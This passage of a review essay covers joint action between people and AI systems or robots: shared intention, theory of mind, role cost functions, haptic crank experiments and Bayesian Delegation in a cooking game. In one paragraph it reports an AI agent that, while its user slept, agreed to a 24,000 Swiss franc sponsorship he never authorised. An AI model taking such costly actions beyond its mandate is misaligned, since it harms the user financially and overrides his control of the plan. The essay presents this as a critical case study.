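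They describe their suggestions as exploratory, but there is some evidence for them. Anca Dragan and colleagues found that people worked more fluently with a robot when its movements made its intention clear than when it moved as they expected or in a purely functional way. Such movements resemble the signals people use when they carry a sofa together, so they fit a human habit and the person doesn't have to learn anything new.

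### Does a partner need to share an intention?

Some philosophers would object that an AI system cannot be a partner in joint action because it lacks the necessary intentions. Much of this argument relies on Bratman's account of *shared cooperative activity*, which *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) sets out as five conditions.

Two people painting a house together illustrate these conditions. Each has to intend that they paint it together, not just that he or she does some painting. Their plans also have to fit together. If one is set on painting the whole house red and the other on painting it blue, they are not cooperating in Bratman's sense, even if the house ends up painted. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) points out that the plans need not be identical, so one person could paint the front while the other paints the back. Each has to respond to what the other does and stay committed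 for as long as the other does. All of this has to be common knowledge between them.

Yao argues that current AI systems do not form joint intentions, take on commitments or share common knowledge. But they adjust to feedback, break a goal into steps and keep track of a long exchange, which can look similar. Yao calls this a "functional illusion" of cooperation and says it leads people to trust the system more and check it less.

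In one of Yao's examples, first reported by the *New York Times*, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In Yao's terms, the man controlled the "what" and the agent controlled the "how". He had never agreed to a large payment as part of the plan.

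Yao, writing about legal liability, borrows the vocabulary of Bratman's conditions to find the point where an interaction departed from what the user had authorised. The vocabulary is useful because the AI system does not meet the conditions, and each missing condition is a place where something can go wrong.

Others reply that Bratman's conditions are too strict. Strasser (2023) and a co-author argue that some interactions with machines are more than tool use, although the machines fall well short of what philosophers usually require of an agent. They propose a separate "AI-stance" for these cases, partly so that people don't start treating the machine as morally responsible. Psychologists disagree about the requirements too. Sebanz and colleagues define joint action without mentioning shared intentions, but Tomasello and others want to require them, because otherwise two people walking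 side by side might count as acting jointly.

Designers often only need an AI partner to function like a human one. Takai's pairs developed useful roles without knowing that they shared a task, and an engineer could build a robot that takes on one of those roles without deciding whether the robot has intentions.

The objection is more serious when the work depends on commitment. Someone carrying a sofa trusts the other person not to let go, and a colleague who can't finish a job usually says so. An AI agent may do these things too, but its user needs more evidence that it will than the fact that it responds well to feedback. Collins and colleagues also wonder whether the word "partnership" assumes two persons who keep choosing to work together, and leave the question open.

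It is less clear how often the likeness misleads people. Yao's evidence that users check less is a 2012 review of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. That review predates today's AI agents. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that people who see a mind in an AI system trust it more. They studied how this happens in conversation, but used language models as both the user and the assistant.

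In 23,400 simulated conversations, most users had an assigned characteristic, such as being outgoing or anxious about close relationships, and the assistant's manner varied. About 34 per cent of user messages treated the assistant as having a mind. This includes questions such as "What do you think?", which a person could ask out of politeness or habit. Telling the assistant to be sycophantic made it present itself as having a mind far more often, but did not change how often users treated it as having one.

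If real people reacted the same way, making assistants less ingratiating would do little to stop users from seeing a mind in them. But that is a big assumption, since anxiety about relationships raised the rate by 2 to 24 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Yan and colleagues present their results as hypotheses to test on people.

### Is mutual adaptation more useful than mind-reading?

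Users may not need an AI system to have theory of mind. In *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop trying to raise AI systems' scores on theory-of-mind tests and instead study how a person and an AI system adapt to each other while working on a project. They add that pretending an AI system has theory of mind may hinder the work. They cite an experiment in which an AI agent's theory of mind made no significant difference to team performance, while two-way communication sometimes reduced performance.

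The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion. Participants said that communicating added to their workload, so the problem may have been the messages rather than the agent's inferences about them. An agent with a good model of its partner might send fewer messages. Yin and colleagues also claim that language models only match patterns. That claim has become harder to defend as the models have improved, but their practical advice doesn't depend on it.

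Yin and colleagues' advice also has much in common with the proposals for mutual theory of mind. Both involve the person and the AI system adjusting to each other, and Yin and colleagues recommend Wang and Goel's framework. The main disagreement is over whether the system needs an explicit model of the person's mind to do this. In Riemer's terms, Yin and colleagues want functional theory of mind and doubt that tests of literal theory of mind will help researchers achieve it.

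### Four misconceptions about building theory of mind

In *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) think that theory of mind could help people and AI systems work together, but that computer scientists, themselves included, often misunderstand the psychology. They describe four misconceptions, deliberately exaggerating each one.

Van der Meulen and colleagues suggest treating theory of mind as the result of several social skills working together, rather than as a single module. A healthcare robot, for example, might have to find out what a patient wants, notice that she is moving towards an object she wants, and persuade her to take her medicine. Brain-imaging studies have not found a single region responsible for theory of mind in people, and which regions are active depends on the task. The suggestion may well be right about people,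 but engineers don't have to organise software like a brain, and van der Meulen and colleagues accept that a dedicated component can be enough for a specific problem.

Van der Meulen and colleagues argue that people mostly follow familiar scripts and reason about other minds when something doesn't fit, and they recommend the same approach for AI systems. For example, if a colleague asks you to open a window on a hot day, you get up without thinking about it. You start to wonder why they asked only when you notice that they are sitting closer to the window than you are.

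Researchers have given several examples of how far a system can get without modelling minds, or with fairly shallow models of them. Maia, a chess program, predicts a person's next move about half the time in positions with several sensible options, using only the board and what it has learned from past human games. In a simulated negotiation game, reasoning about the other player's view of one's own thinking helped up to about three levels, after which the benefits dropped off.

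The order in which children develop theory of mind varies across cultures. Unlike the Western children Wellman describes, children in Iran and China tend to understand that someone can lack knowledge before they understand that beliefs can differ. Evidence also suggests that people more easily understand others who are like them. On one view, autistic and non-autistic people each find it easier to understand members of their own group.

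An AI system differs from any person much more than people differ from each other. It has no human body or upbringing, and its sensors may be quite unlike human eyes and ears. Van der Meulen and colleagues therefore tell developers, "Do not fake it", meaning that a system should not encourage people to assume it is more like them than it is. They want users to learn how the particular system works, and they want the system to explain how it interprets what the user is doing. Ashktorab and colleagues propose something similar but expect less of the user.

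High scores on theory-of-mind tests don't establish that current AI systems have theory of mind. Psychologists trust these tests for children partly because the scores correlate with other milestones in social development, but nobody has shown that an AI system's scores predict how well it deals with people. Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend testing systems in real social situations where something unexpected happens. The models they discuss are now old, but newer models with higher scores would still need this kind of test.

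### Should an AI partner be like a person?

Copying the human pair could also waste what machines do differently. Collins and colleagues describe a possible trade-off, in which an AI system that is easier to predict and understand is worse at making up for its user's limitations.

They illustrate this with a student stuck on a proof. One AI system lists theorems the student already knows, which is easy to follow but doesn't help. Another responds with a dense passage of formal mathematics that might contain the answer, but the student can't tell what it means or how to use it. A better system suggests one new step that builds on the student's own sketch of the proof, and the student then tries to work it in.

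Collins and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the most accurate AI system is not always the best teammate. They don't want machines to be entirely predictable, since good human collaborators also surprise and teach each other. They mention that strategies from game-playing AI systems have changed how people play against one another.

The trade-off is plausible, but they have not tried to measure it, and it may be weaker than their diagram suggests. WatChat, for example, starts from the programmer's mistaken belief and explains something the programmer did not know. A good enough explanation can make an unfamiliar idea easy to use. However, explanations take time, so the trade-off could be sharper when a person has to react quickly.

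Research on human pairs doesn't imply that partners should be alike. Takai's pairs developed consistent roles only on the uneven beam. Van der Meulen and colleagues suggest dividing work between people and AI systems along similar lines. In their hospital example, the robot notices a small change in a patient's behaviour and works out what to ask, and a human carer decides how to put the questions and responds to the answers. A designer would borrow the practice of giving each partner the part that suits them, without making the robot behave like a second carer.

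### From milliseconds to hours

Much of the evidence about roles in human pairs comes from tasks that last seconds or minutes, and some of it concerns differences of milliseconds. But an AI agent may work for hours before its user looks at the result, as the agent in the Davos case did.

Longer tasks also give partners different problems. People tracing shapes can see a mistake at once and correct it at the next crossing point, but an agent that misunderstands a request in the evening can spend the whole night building on the mistake. Partners in a long task do have time to discuss who should do what, unlike people tapping in time with each other. Predicting a partner's movements to a fraction of a second doesn't help two partners write a report together, and knowing what the partner has misunderstood probably matters more.

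There isn't much evidence about human pairs over these longer periods either. Collins and colleagues call for new experiments and mention two existing tasks that could serve as models. In one, two people collaborate on a computer-aided design. In the other, groups develop small inventions and pass them on, much faster than in real life. Collins and colleagues would also ask participants whether the collaboration felt fair and respectful, which measures of speed and accuracy would miss.

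Findings from short tasks can still suggest what to look for. Someone supervising an AI agent might hold back, as Curioni's followers may have done, and check its work less carefully because they expect it to catch its own mistakes. But they might instead be busy or bored. Researchers could test this by giving people and AI agents a task lasting several hours and varying what each person believes about the agent's ability to correct itself.

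## What happened when robots were given roles taken from human pairs?

To give a robot a human role, engineers must first describe it precisely enough for a machine to carry out. A person moving a table understands "you lead", but a robot's controller must calculate how hard to push at every moment. Researchers have specified several roles this precisely and built some of them into machines. In the most direct test, people mistook a machine playing a human role for a real person, but did not take up the other role as a partner in a human pair would have.

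### Roles as cost functions

Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet (2012), in *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors*, define a role by what an agent tries to minimise. They build on evidence that a person moving an object alone acts as if minimising the sum of error (how far the object is from where it should be) and effort. Engineers call such a sum a *cost function*. Someone with a partner may also take account of the partner's error and effort, but can only estimate them.

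In the table below, $E_1$ and $U_1$ are the first agent's error and effort, and $E_2$ and $U_2$ are the second agent's. A hat marks one agent's estimate of the other's cost.

| Arrangement | First agent minimises | Second agent minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent work | $E_1 + U_1$ | $E_2 + U_2$ |
| Collaboration | $E_1 + U_1 + \hat{E}_2 + \hat{U}_2$ | $E_2 + U_2 + \hat{E}_1 + \hat{U}_1$ |
| One-sided assistance (the second agent helps) | $E_1 + U_1$ | $\hat{E}_1 + \hat{U}_1$ |
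| Teaching (the second agent teaches) | $E_1 + U_1$ | $\hat{E}_1 + U_2$ |

A helper ignores its own effort. A teacher wants the student to succeed but minimizes its own effort, which leaves the student more to do. Collaboration becomes competition if both agents count the partner's costs as negative, because each then gains from making things harder for the other.

Suppose two agents have to push a table 60 centimetres. Each unit of push moves it one centimetre, so if they push 20 and 25 units, it stops 15 centimetres short. Each agent's error is the square of the remaining distance, and its effort is the square of its own push. Both agents want the table in the same place, so their errors are equal.

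Take two agents who each count only their own costs. If the second pushes 20 units, the first has 40 centimetres left to deal with. Pushing 20 gives it a cost of 20² + 20², or 800. Pushing 30 would bring the table closer but cost 10² + 30², or 1,000, and pushing 10 would also cost 1,000. So the best reply to a push of 20 is another push of 20, and neither agent can do better by changing only its own push. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*. The other cost functions lead to different equilibria:

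| Arrangement | First agent's push | Second agent's push | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent work | 20 | 20 | 20 cm |
| Collaboration | 24 | 24 | 12 cm |
| One-sided assistance | 0 | 60 | 0 cm |
| Teaching | 24 | 12 | 24 cm |

Collaborators get the table closer than independent agents do because each counts the remaining distance twice, once for itself and once for its partner. The helper does all the work. In the last row, the teacher gives its own effort double weight. If it gave that effort normal weight, teaching would produce the same result as independent work, because the student's error is also the teacher's in this task.

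Jarrassé and colleagues point out that stroke patients recover movement only when they actively try to move, not when they can rely on a robot to move the arm for them. A rehabilitation robot should therefore use the teaching function, which limits the robot's help so that the patient still has to make an effort.

Jarrassé and colleagues also simulated two people moving a one-kilogram object two metres. The teacher exerted 0.75 times as much effort as a hard-working student but 3.59 times as much as a lazy one, even though the teacher's cost function stayed the same. An agent's share of the work therefore depends on its partner's cost function as well as its own.

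The simulations show that these functions can produce recognisable roles, but not that people use these functions. The simulations also leave out errors in sensing the partner's actions and any history between the partners, both of which could matter as two people settle into roles.

### How two people share a crank

Researchers later gave a motor the roles that people had taken in an experiment with a two-handled crank. In *Haptically Linked Dyads*, Reed, Peshkin and colleagues (2006) had 15 pairs of students stand at opposite ends of the crank, separated by a curtain and told not to speak. A projector showed a target on a disk attached to the crank. The students had to turn the crank as fast as they could until a mark was inside the target, then hold it there until the next target appeared. Each student also did the task alone. The crank had twice the inertia for pairs, so they could not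 gain simply by sharing the load.

Individuals took 680 milliseconds on average. Pairs were 54.5 milliseconds faster, a gain of about eight per cent, and 24.8 milliseconds faster than their faster member alone. Only two of the thirty students were faster alone than with their partner. The improvement appeared within the first twenty trials.

Many of the students nevertheless felt that their partner was getting in the way. They had some reason to, because people pushed 2.1 times as hard in pairs as alone, and most of the extra force opposed the partner.

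*Haptic cooperation between people, and between people and machines* (2006), by the same group, looks at how the partners divided the work. A pair has to speed the crank up and then slow it down to reach a target, and the researchers calculated how much of the useful force each partner supplied in each phase. A partner who supplied half the force in both phases had not specialised, and one who supplied all the force for speeding up and none for slowing down had specialised completely.

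Eleven of the 15 pairs divided the work this way significantly more than by direction, where one partner pushes left and the other right. In one strongly specialised pair, the partner who started each movement kept pushing forwards while the other braked.

Specialising might help because each person has fewer actions to manage, and the one who brakes can prepare in advance. But the evidence that specialising caused the improvement is indirect. By a rough calculation from the published times, the eleven specialised pairs averaged about 643 milliseconds and the other four about 638. These figures don't account for how fast each person was alone, so the specialised pairs may still have gained more from working together.

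The opposing forces are also hard to reconcile with the idea that partners minimise error and effort, since pushing against each other takes effort and doesn't move the crank. Reed and Peshkin (2008), in *Physical Collaboration of Human-Human and Human-Robot Teams*, compare the steady opposing force to how a person tenses opposing muscles to stiffen an arm against knocks. However, they found that pairs had no effective way of dealing with brief disturbances. The opposing force might also be a form of communication, because it lets the partners feel each other through the crank.

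### Replacing one partner with a motor

Reed and colleagues next tested whether a motor could take one of the two roles. Eleven students used the same crank, each opposite someone who appeared to be another participant but worked for the researchers. In the joint trials, a motor hidden under the table did the pushing.

The researchers averaged the force each student had used alone and multiplied it by 2.1, the increase they had seen in pairs. The motor played this force back while the crank was speeding up and then stopped pushing, which left the student free to specialise in braking. The motor also simulated the inertia of a human arm, so the crank would feel as if someone were holding the other handle.

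Ten of the eleven students thought they were working with a person, and the other wasn't sure. But they were only 5.8 milliseconds faster with the motor than alone, while human pairs gained 54.5 milliseconds, a statistically significant difference. None of the students specialised. They pushed about as hard at the start as they did alone, even though the motor was providing enough force to start the movement. They then began braking earlier than usual and briefly pushed against the motor.

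The group reported the same outcome in two later papers. In *Replicating Human-Human Physical Interaction* (2007), people again believed that a robot was human but did not take the role that would have complemented the robot's. Reed and Peshkin call the experiment a "Haptic Turing Test", after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. The robot passed in that people consciously believed it was human, but they did not move as they would have with a human partner.

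### Why did the gain disappear?

Nearly all the students believed their partner was human, so knowing it was a machine can't explain why they failed to specialise. Lack of practice is also an unlikely explanation, because human pairs improved within twenty trials and the students worked with the motor for two blocks of trials.

Reed and colleagues think the motor failed because it only played back a recording. Two people can each feel what the other is doing and adjust, both during a movement and from one trial to the next. The motor pushed the same way whatever the student did, so only the student could adjust.

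People don't always need a partner who adjusts. In Konvalinka's tapping experiment, people kept time with a steady computer as well as pairs did with each other. But tapping together requires only good timing. People sharing a crank also have to settle how hard each will push and when one will take over from the other.

The motor may also have been a poor copy of the human role. In the specialised pair described above, the partner who started the movement kept pushing while the other braked, but the motor stopped pushing. Its force also came from people working alone, multiplied by a constant, rather than from someone who had specialised in a pair. Students may have been missing the force that people use to judge when to take over from a partner. The robot in the 2007 paper was programmed to perform one of the typical specialised roles and was no more successful. That counts against this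 explanation, but how strongly depends on how closely the robot matched a person.

A third possibility is that the researchers gave the motor a role that did not suit every student. In human pairs, the roles emerge, so perhaps the person who is better at braking ends up doing it. The motor always did the speeding up, which would have been wrong for students who were better at speeding up than braking. But then some of the students who were better at braking should have specialised in it, and none did.

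The most likely explanation seems to be that the recording did not respond to the students. Their early braking looks like a correction to an unexpected push, but the experiment did not compare the recording with a responsive motor.

A larger experiment could separate these explanations by using the same crank with several motors. One would play back the original recording, another would keep pushing while the student braked, and a third would adjust its force from trial to trial. If people specialised only with the third, the explanation would be that the original recording did not respond to its partner.

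### Machines that respond to a person

Some machines that do respond have worked about as well as human partners. *Physically interacting individuals estimate the partner's goal to enhance their movements* (Takagi, Ganesh and colleagues, 2017) proposed that physically connected people use touch to estimate where the other is trying to go and improve their own movements. When the team built this model into a robot, people's performance and learning improved much as they did with a human partner.

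The robot can benefit too. In *Improving Tracking through Human-Robot Sensory Augmentation* (2020), a robot estimates the path a person is trying to follow and combines that estimate with its own uncertain measurement of a moving target. If both are following the same target, the person's movements give the robot a second source of information about where the target is going.

These results don't contradict Reed's, because partners can follow a target together without specialising. The stiffness of the connection between them may also matter, and Reed's crank was rigid. According to Medical Xpress' *Stiffness of connection influences exchange of physical cues during coordinated movements* (2018), earlier research found that one partner follows the other when the connection is stiff, as when two people move a table, but that such roles do not emerge when it is soft, as with a mattress. A robot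 that improves someone's tracking might still fail to get them to take on a complementary role on the crank.

People do not necessarily want a robot to behave like a person. Ivanova, Carboni and colleagues (2020), in *For Motion Assistance Humans Prefer to Rely on a Robot*, compared Takagi's responsive robot with a human partner and with a machine that guided people along a set path. People recognised the guidance as robotic but, as the paper's full title indicates, did not hold that against a machine when the human alternative was unpredictable.

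### People who follow a robot

People can also change how much they lead to suit a machine's behaviour. In *Follow the force*, Liu, Leib and Franklin (2023) asked 11 people to control the left end of a virtual board while an artificial agent controlled the right. Each pair had to tilt the board to roll a ball into a target area and keep it there for a second and a half.

The agent followed a fixed rule, moving its end of the board in proportion to the ball's speed and distance from the target. An active version responded six times as strongly as a passive one. For example, with the ball at rest ten centimetres from the target, the active agent would aim to move its end by 1.8 centimetres and the passive agent by 0.3.

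Liu and colleagues defined the leader as whoever contributed more to tilting the board. By that definition, all 11 participants led the passive agent and followed the active one. When participants could feel the forces on the board through the handle, their share of the tilting moved closer to half with both agents.

Feeling the forces also improved coordination, but only with the active agent. The two ends spent more time moving together to tilt the board, and people followed the agent's movements with less delay. Liu and colleagues suggest that followers use touch to stay coordinated, while leaders concentrate on the ball. Or the passive agent may have moved so little that there wasn't much to feel. Touch didn't significantly change how long the task took with either agent.

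The team then replaced the person with a simulated controller that minimised a single cost function. Using the same function with both agents, the controller led the passive one and followed the active one, as people had. Similarly, in the table-pushing example, an agent that counts only its own costs pushes 30 units if its partner does nothing, but only 10 if its partner pushes 40.

This complicates the idea that a role is a cost function. Someone who follows may have the same aims as someone who leads, but a more active partner. A robot therefore shouldn't infer that a person wants to do little because they are doing little. The simulated controller also had an exact model of how the agent would behave, while people had to learn this through practice. Predicting the agent's behavior in this way doesn't require any idea of what the agent believes or wants.

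Liu's agent followed a fixed rule, so like Reed's motor, it couldn't learn. But it responded to the ball, and therefore to the effects of the person's actions, while the motor played back its recording regardless. This fits Reed's explanation, but the comparison is loose because Liu's participants only had to change how much of the same job they did, while Reed's had to take on a different one. Liu's study also had no human pairs, so it can't show whether people would have divided the work the same way with each other.

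### Swapping roles in training

A robot's designers can copy the way human teams learn their roles instead of copying a role itself. In *cross-training*, team members practise each other's jobs to learn what the others need. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) adapted this for a person and a robot in *Human-robot cross-training* and tested it with 36 people.

The robot has a model of the actions it needs to take and the actions it expects from the person. In the usual approach, reinforcement learning, the person rewards or penalises the robot's actions, and the robot gradually learns which ones the person prefers. In cross-training, the person also does the robot's job for a while, and the robot learns by watching.

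Suppose a person puts screws in place and a robot drills them in. One person might want each screw drilled immediately, while another might want to place them all first. A robot that learns from rewards finds out only whether its last action was welcome, so it may need many attempts to discover the preferred order. A person who takes over the drilling shows the robot the order directly, and may also find out what makes the driller's job difficult.

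According to MIT News, each team first trained in a virtual environment, half using rewards and half switching roles midway through the session (cross-training). They then did the real task, with the person and the robot each keeping to their own job. The cross-trained teams performed significantly better, and people's trust in the robot and opinion of its performance also differed significantly between the two methods. Nikolaidis and Shah conclude that modelling robot teamwork on effective human practices may be the best way to make it fluent.

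The experiment supports cross-training as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of swapping roles. The robots in the cross-training group received demonstrations as well as rewards, and a demonstration can carry much more information than a reward. A fairer comparison would include a group in which people demonstrated the robot's job but the robot didn't take over theirs. If cross-training still did better, people would probably be gaining something from seeing the robot do their job.

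It would also help to know how much of the improvement came from the person. *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* reports that the robot's model is quantitatively comparable to a person's knowledge of both roles, so both partners may have learned. In Fletcher's study, children who had played one role were better at the other when they switched. Adults who have done a robot's job might also get better at their own, even if the robot learned nothing.

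### Changing roles during the task

Cross-trained partners return to fixed roles for the real task, but other robots change roles as they work, which roboticists call *dynamic role allocation*. Jarrassé and colleagues found very few examples when they reviewed the field in 2012. Most robots, including "cobots" (collaborative robots), were assigned the role of assistant.

One exception was the robot of Mörtl and colleagues (2012), which, according to Jarrassé and colleagues, continuously adjusted its help to how much its partner was contributing. Another robot used an estimate of how much the person disagreed with its actions. In a further study, the person and the machine negotiated their roles.

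A rule for adjusting a robot's role has to account for the person adjusting too. In the table-pushing example, suppose the robot always supplies whatever push the person doesn't, and the person doesn't care how hard the robot works. If both start by pushing 30 units, the person soon finds that 15 is enough. The robot raises its push to 45, and the person drops to 7.5. Soon the robot is doing nearly all the pushing, though neither partner chose this. That might suit someone carrying furniture, but it would be bad for a patient who needs the exercise.

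More recent work gives robots other reasons to change roles. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) groups the methods by what they take into account, such as a worker's tiredness, mental workload and preferences, or the layout of the workspace. It describes a system that decides from moment to moment whether the person or the robot should lead, depending on whose input is more informative and reliable.

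Human partners also consider who is tired and who can see the stairs, but a robot can use signals that a human colleague would not have. For example, sensors on a person's skin can reveal a movement before it is visible by detecting muscle activity. The person can't read the robot in this way, so Lagomarsino and colleagues also want robots to make their state and next actions clear. Otherwise, a robot could hand over the lead at the right moment and leave the person waiting for it to move.

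## How can a machine infer what its partner is doing and take the complementary part?

Two people turning a crank can each feel how hard the other is pushing. People cooking together get less direct evidence about each other. If one walks towards the tomatoes, the other has to guess whether he means to chop them or is on his way to the sink, and then find something useful to do.

Some researchers program the machine to work out which goal would explain its partner's actions. Others let it practise with many partners until it learns how to respond.

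### Working backwards from actions to goals

*Inverse planning* infers a person's goal by finding one that would make their actions sensible, whereas ordinary planning starts with a goal and finds actions to achieve it. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) introduces the idea with a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly stops, and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand. Several goals fit what she did, so an observer also has to consider which goals were likely in the first place.

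Bayes' rule combines the two considerations. If $g$ is a possible goal, $a$ is the action and $s$ is the situation, then

$$P(g \mid a, s) \propto P(a \mid g, s)\,P(g)$$

Here $P(g)$ is how likely the goal seemed before the action (the *prior*), and $P(a \mid g, s)$ is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way (the *likelihood*). The observer multiplies the two for every goal, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

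The likelihood depends on an assumption that people act roughly rationally. They usually choose actions that serve their goals, but sometimes make mistakes. A common way to write this, which *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses in a simple form, is

$$P(a \mid g, s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\big)$$

$Q_g(s,a)$ measures how good the action is for reaching the goal, and $\beta$ is how rational the observer assumes the person is. When $\beta$ is zero, every action is equally likely whatever the goal, so watching the person reveals nothing about the goal. When $\beta$ is very large, the observer expects the person to make almost no mistakes.

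Suppose Ben is standing between a tomato three steps to his left and a lettuce three steps to his right. If he wants the tomato, reaching it takes three steps in total if he first steps left and five if he first steps right. With $\beta$ at 1.3, someone who wants the tomato steps left 93 per cent of the time, and someone who wants the lettuce does so 7 per cent of the time, so one step left is strong evidence that Ben wants the tomato. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the figures are 73 and 27 per cent, and the same step is much weaker evidence.

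Baker and colleagues tested such models by showing people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze and asking about its goal. The models predicted people's answers well, which suggests people do something similar. But the models assumed the figure knew everything about the maze. In the false-belief test, such a model would assume Jill knew her toy had moved, so when she went to the drawer, it would infer that she wanted something else. Baker and colleagues describe how to extend the framework to beliefs, but the observer must then compare more possible explanations.

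The rationality assumption is also a problem when people repeat the same mistake. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) notes that the usual formula allows for occasional random errors but not systematic ones. A novice cook who plans only one step ahead will repeatedly have to go back for a plate, and the formula treats each trip as an independent random error.

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model a person who plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again, so their system can infer the person's goal even from a failing plan, including one that forces the person to backtrack. An assistant needs this ability more than most observers do, since people often need help when their plan isn't working.

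### Dividing the work with Bayesian Delegation

*Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) turns inverse planning into a method for sharing work called *Bayesian Delegation*. The agents are cooks in a simplified version of the game *Overcooked*. The kitchen is a grid, each cook can carry one object at a time, and the cooks cannot talk. A recipe consists of subtasks, such as chopping a tomato or putting it on a plate, and some must be done before others.

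Each cook first lists every way to assign the available subtasks. With two cooks, Ana and Ben, and two subtasks, chopping the tomato and chopping the lettuce, there are four possibilities. Ana could take the tomato and Ben the lettuce, or the reverse, or they could work together on either one. Sometimes they have to share a subtask. If Ben can reach the tomato but only Ana can reach the knife, he has to pass it to her over the counter.

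The cook then gives each assignment a starting probability. Assignments that include a subtask nobody can start yet, such as plating a tomato that is still whole, get zero. Of the others, those that would take less time get higher probabilities.

After every time step, the cook updates these probabilities using what everyone just did. If $d$ is an assignment, $d_i$ is cook $i$'s subtask in it, and $H$ is the history so far,

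$$P(d \mid H) \propto P(d)\prod_{t}\prod_{i} P(a_{i,t} \mid s_t, d_i)$$

So an assignment gains probability when each cook's actions make sense for the subtask it gives them.

Suppose Ana first thinks Ben is equally likely to chop the tomato or the lettuce. He takes a step towards the tomato, which he would do with probability 0.7 if he were going to chop it and 0.2 if he were going to chop the lettuce. This gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for the tomato and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the lettuce, so the probability that he will chop the tomato is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.10), or about 0.78. A second, similar step raises it to about 0.92. If he then takes a step that favours the lettuce just as strongly, it falls back to about 0.78.

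Ana also treats her own actions as evidence. She updates her beliefs as an onlooker would, using what both cooks have visibly done and ignoring her own private intentions. Both cooks therefore reason from the same evidence, which helps them settle on the same assignment. The table shows the probabilities if Ana steps towards the lettuce each time Ben steps towards the tomato, with the same likelihoods for both cooks.

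| Assignment | At the start | After one step each | After two steps each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben on tomato, Ana on lettuce | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Both on tomato | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Both on lettuce | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Ben on lettuce, Ana on tomato | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Finally, each cook picks the most probable assignment and plans a next move. If the assignment gives the cooks different subtasks, Ana predicts Ben's route and plans her own around it. If it gives them the same subtask, she imagines a single planner controlling both cooks and carries out her part of the plan. The cooks repeat the process at every step and reset their starting probabilities whenever someone finishes a subtask or a new one becomes possible.

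### How much does watching the partner help?

Wu and colleagues compared Bayesian Delegation with four simpler agents, each lacking part of the method. Teams of identical agents cooked three recipes in three kitchens, with a limit of 100 time steps. The table gives the average number of steps they took.

| Agent | How it differs | Two cooks | Three cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | | 35.3 | 34.5 |
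| Fixed Beliefs | Never updates on what others do | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Uniform Priors | Starts with all assignments equally likely | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Divide and Conquer | Never shares a subtask | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Greedy | Ignores what others are working on | 71.1 | 75.9 |

Bayesian Delegation was fastest, but for pairs, little of its advantage came from watching the partner. The Fixed Beliefs agent, which learns nothing from its partner's behaviour, took only 2.3 steps longer, with standard errors of about 1.5 on each average. A good starting guess mattered much more. The Uniform Priors agent, which watches its partner but starts with no information about which assignments are sensible, took 15 steps longer than Bayesian Delegation. Being able to share a subtask mattered even more, partly because a counter separated the cooks in one kitchen and they had to pass things across it.

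Watching was more useful in larger teams and harder tasks. With three cooks, the gap between Bayesian Delegation and Fixed Beliefs grew to almost seven steps. Wu and colleagues also describe a salad that two cooks could assemble in three different orders, in the kitchen where neither could do everything alone. Agents that didn't learn from each other often got stuck, for example with one holding the plate and the other the lettuce, each waiting for the other to put something down. Agents using Bayesian Delegation usually got out of this because one would give way.

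An agent that works with people will meet partners who reason differently, so the team also tested mixed pairs. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, gives the results for each pairing. Two Greedy agents took 71 steps, but a Greedy agent with a Bayesian Delegation partner took 59. Averaged over all partners, though, Bayesian Delegation took 48.3 steps and Uniform Priors, the version without the sensible starting guess, took 48.8, so the guess barely helped with unfamiliar partners.

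In a separate experiment, sixty people watched six short scenes of two agents cooking, without playing themselves, and judged which subtask each agent was doing as the scene unfolded. Bayesian Delegation's beliefs correlated with their judgements more closely than those of the other four agents. In some scenes, the first moves were ambiguous. A cook who puts a chopped tomato on the counter might be about to plate it or freeing her hands to chop the lettuce. People and the model both became more certain over the next few steps.

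Wu and colleagues chose the value of $\beta$, 1.3, to match people's judgements, so a little of the model's agreement with those judgements comes from fitting. More importantly, agreeing with people who are watching a kitchen is different from cooking with someone who has a job to do and is also responding to the agent.

*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tested a different method by pairing human players with three versions of an agent. One version predicted the person's behaviour and chose its own action accordingly. For example, when it predicted that the person would deliver a finished soup, it started on onions for the next one. This version had the highest average score in all five kitchens. A version that made predictions without explicitly using them to choose its actions came second, and one that made no predictions came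 last, though not every difference was statistically significant. This fits Riemer's distinction between predicting a partner and adapting to one.

### What Bayesian Delegation leaves out

A Bayesian Delegation agent doesn't detect when it has finished its part of a shared subtask. Suppose it has to put a tomato on the counter for its partner to chop. It could then start on something else, but it stays assigned to the tomato until its partner has chopped it. Two people would rarely have this problem, because each knows which part is theirs.

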